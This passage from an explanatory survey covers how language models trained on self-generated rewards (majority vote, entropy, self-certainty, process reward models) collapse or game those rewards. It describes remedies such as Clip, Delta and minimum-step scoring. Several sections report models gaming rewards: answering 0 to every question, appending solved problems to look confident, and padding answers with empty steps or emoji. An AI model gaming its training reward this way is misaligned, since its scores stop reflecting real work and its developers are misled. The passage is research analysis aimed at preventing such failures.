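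In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found similar gains with the majority vote. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on three sets of problems. For two of the sets, its best accuracy on new problems essentially matched that of a model trained on correct answers.

But a higher score does not always mean better reasoning. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorted Qwen2.5-3B's answers to roughly 500 problems by whether they were right and whether they were in the required box.

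| Training step | Right and boxed | Right but not boxed | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, but that is the number of wrong answers.) The test counts only boxed answers, so the model's score rose over the first 20 steps because it had learned to finish its answers properly, even though it solved no more problems.

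Zhang and colleagues also show how this can go too far. Asked for the remainder of a polynomial division, an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model found the right answer, −13x + 3, but kept checking it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of training on token-level entropy, the model answered correctly and briefly. After 80 steps, it added 5 − 12 + 7 − 8 − 5, got −5 instead of −13, and boxed the wrong answer without checking. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a second thought, became less common in most of the models they trained.

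### Later collapse

With self-certainty as the reward, most of Zhang and colleagues' models finished below their starting accuracy on MATH500:

| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 67.0% |
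| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 49.6% |

The mathematics model kept improving, while the Instruct model, which already followed instructions well, got worse from the start. Results also depended on the reward and the test. With token-level entropy as the reward, Qwen3-4B's score rose to 78.8% on MATH500 by step 80 but fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on AIME 2025, a small set of harder problems.

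Shafayat and colleagues saw a more severe failure on their hardest set of problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward for agreement jumped. The model began writing nearly random tokens followed by almost the same final answer to every question. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and received the full reward both times.

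He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent such collapses. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems with each of the five rewards, and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of answers per question. The model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable combination, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

The form of the collapse depended on the formula:

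- *Majority vote and self-certainty* made the model worse gradually.
- *Probability* made answers too short, because every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003.
- *Both entropy rewards* led to repetition. If a 100-token answer averages 0.5 bits of entropy per token, adding 900 repeated tokens at 0.01 bits each cuts the average to 0.059.

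These experiments all used fairly small models, so they do not show whether much larger ones would collapse as quickly.

### Where the comparison with robots fails

A pretrained language model's confidence often indicates whether its answer is right, so rewarding confidence can bring out knowledge the model already has. This works only where confidence and correctness are correlated. A robot, by contrast, can predict a blank wall accurately without learning anything about where its goal is.

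He et al. tested this by training a model separately on each of 25 problems, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 of the 25 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model had favoured at the start, whether right or wrong. But when they trained it on problems where its most confident answers were mostly wrong, it learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

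Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how training on wrong votes can still make correct answers more likely. All questions share the same model parameters, and each update combines the changes from a whole batch of questions. At normal batch sizes, a question's own contribution causes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch for one model, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

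Wilson and colleagues then compared the directions of these updates, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For the same model, updates from two different sets of questions scored 0.61 when both sets used correct answers and 0.60 when one used votes instead. Using votes therefore added almost no difference in direction beyond that from using different questions.

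This works only if the errors are unrelated. Randomly reversing 30% of the correct rewards shrinks the average update but doesn't change its direction, as with the randomly reversed hints described earlier. When the same share was reversed using one rule for all questions, based on answer length, the average update lost that direction.

This may also explain the later collapse, although Wilson and colleagues did not test that. A model can make the error "always answer 0" on every question, so once 0 starts winning votes, more questions would reinforce the error instead of cancelling it. Even without a collapse, their model trained on correct answers ended ahead of the one trained on votes.

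It is less clear which models will benefit. Zhang et al. found that models with more varied output at the start gained more, but He et al. object that such models also collapsed sooner in their tests. He et al. suggest training a model briefly on the majority vote and recording when fewer than 1% of its rewards still match those it would get for correct answers. Across seven models, those that took longer to reach this point gained more from ordinary training on correct answers.

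### Delaying or preventing the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy peaks. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about the same step on several tests, so a small set of problems with known answers was enough to show when to stop. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also kept the model improving for three passes through the data.

Small training sets also make collapse less likely. In He and colleagues' 600-step runs, models trained on 128 problems or fewer did not collapse, while those trained on 512 or more did. The researchers suggest that a model can memorise a separate answer for each problem in a small set without changing its general behaviour. In one run, the model improved on other tests even though the initial vote was wrong on almost all of 32 problems.

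Freezing part of the reward can help or hurt. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every question and used those stored answers throughout training. This kept training stable, probably because a model that always answered 0 would earn a reward only where the stored answer was 0. Zhao and colleagues froze the model that measured self-certainty. After about 100 steps, the model in training learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. Unlike the stored votes, which tied the reward to each question, the frozen scorer rewarded confident text on any subject.

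Zhao and colleagues avoided that failure by measuring self-certainty with the current model. The underlying incentive remains, however, and Zhang and colleagues' models got worse when trained with the same kind of reward.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) uses votes on reworded versions of each question. In tests on three models where accuracy fell sharply with ordinary voting, it stayed stable with this method. But a model that always answers 0 would still give matching answers to both versions, so rewording makes the collapse harder to reach but doesn't remove the reward for it.

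### Rewards for each reasoning step

Designers can also reward a model for each step of its reasoning. A second model, called a process reward model, is trained to judge whether steps are correct, and it scores each step as the first model writes it. These scores are shaping rewards, and the reward for a correct final answer is the task reward.

If training adds the step scores together, a model can get more reward by writing more steps. This resembles the profitable loops in earlier sections, except that the model does not need to undo its progress. For example, if a correct answer is worth 5 points and an empty step scores 0.13, 39 empty steps are worth more than the correct answer.

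*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that, when asked for the tenth term of a sequence, wrote a few sensible steps and then many containing only a single word or an emoji. The scoring model gave 0.13 to a step containing only the word "nothing", and the whole answer received a total reward of 146.42. A fixed penalty per step does not reliably prevent this, because any step that scores more than the penalty still raises the total.

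### Clipping, differences and minimums

Gao and colleagues propose two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score r and replaces any positive result with zero:

min(r − η, 0).

With the threshold η set to 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 earns 0 and an empty step that scores 0.13 loses 0.77, so padding can no longer earn reward. The model may still gain by leaving out a useful step that scores below the threshold.

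*Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last earns nothing beyond the reward for a correct answer. For four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.9. The scores in between cancel, so the total equals the first step's score however many steps follow.

Delta is the remedy most like potential-based shaping, because its terms cancel in the same way, but it lacks the same guarantee. The remaining shaping reward equals the score of the step the model is about to choose, so it depends on that choice.

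Suppose one step scores 0.9 and leads to a correct answer 60% of the time, while another scores 0.2 and succeeds 70% of the time. If a correct answer adds 5 to the reward, the first step has an expected reward of 0.9 + 3.0 = 3.9 and the second 0.2 + 3.5 = 3.7, so training favours the worse step. The distortion is limited because a score between 0 and 1 can outweigh at most a 20-percentage-point difference in the chance of success. An exact potential-based version would reward each step for the rise in score since the previous step and subtract the final score at the end.

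Gao and colleagues tested the remedies on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows its accuracy on the MATH test when it always chose the most likely next token.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and summed step scores (after one pass) | 11.2% |
| Correct answer and Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answer, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

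The remedies prevented the damage from summed scores, but even the best combination beat the correct-answer reward by less than one percentage point.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum with the *minimum*, so an answer is worth only as much as its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one receives that lowest score, and later steps receive zero. In practice, they use a smooth approximation that gives low scores more weight:

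r_i* = r_i × exp(−r_i/T) / Σ exp(−r_j/T).

As T approaches zero, only the lowest score counts.

In one example, a wrong answer had three planning steps followed by six solution steps. The planning steps scored well, but several solution steps scored badly. When the rewards were summed, the total from the first step onward was 2.54, so training made planning more likely and the incorrect solution steps less likely. A model can exploit this by planning without solving the problem. When the minimum reward was used instead, training made all nine steps less likely, with the largest effect on the first incorrect step.

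Cheng and colleagues trained a model on its lowest step score, which adding an empty step can never raise. Using step scores alone, this method needed about 30% as many training steps to match the performance of rewarding correct answers. Training on the sum of the step scores collapsed almost immediately. Their best model was also rewarded for correct answers on a tenth of the problems.

However, scoring an answer by its lowest-scoring step can favour answers with too few steps. If each step has an independent 10% chance of a bad score, a ten-step answer has only a 35% chance of avoiding any bad scores, while a one-step answer has a 90% chance. Cheng and colleagues saw models reduce their answers to one step or none, but they link the one-step answers to how training calculated the average reward used for comparison. They changed that calculation to prevent the problem.

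Even with automatic checks of final answers, some long, repetitive answers passed, and rewarding them made training collapse within five updates.
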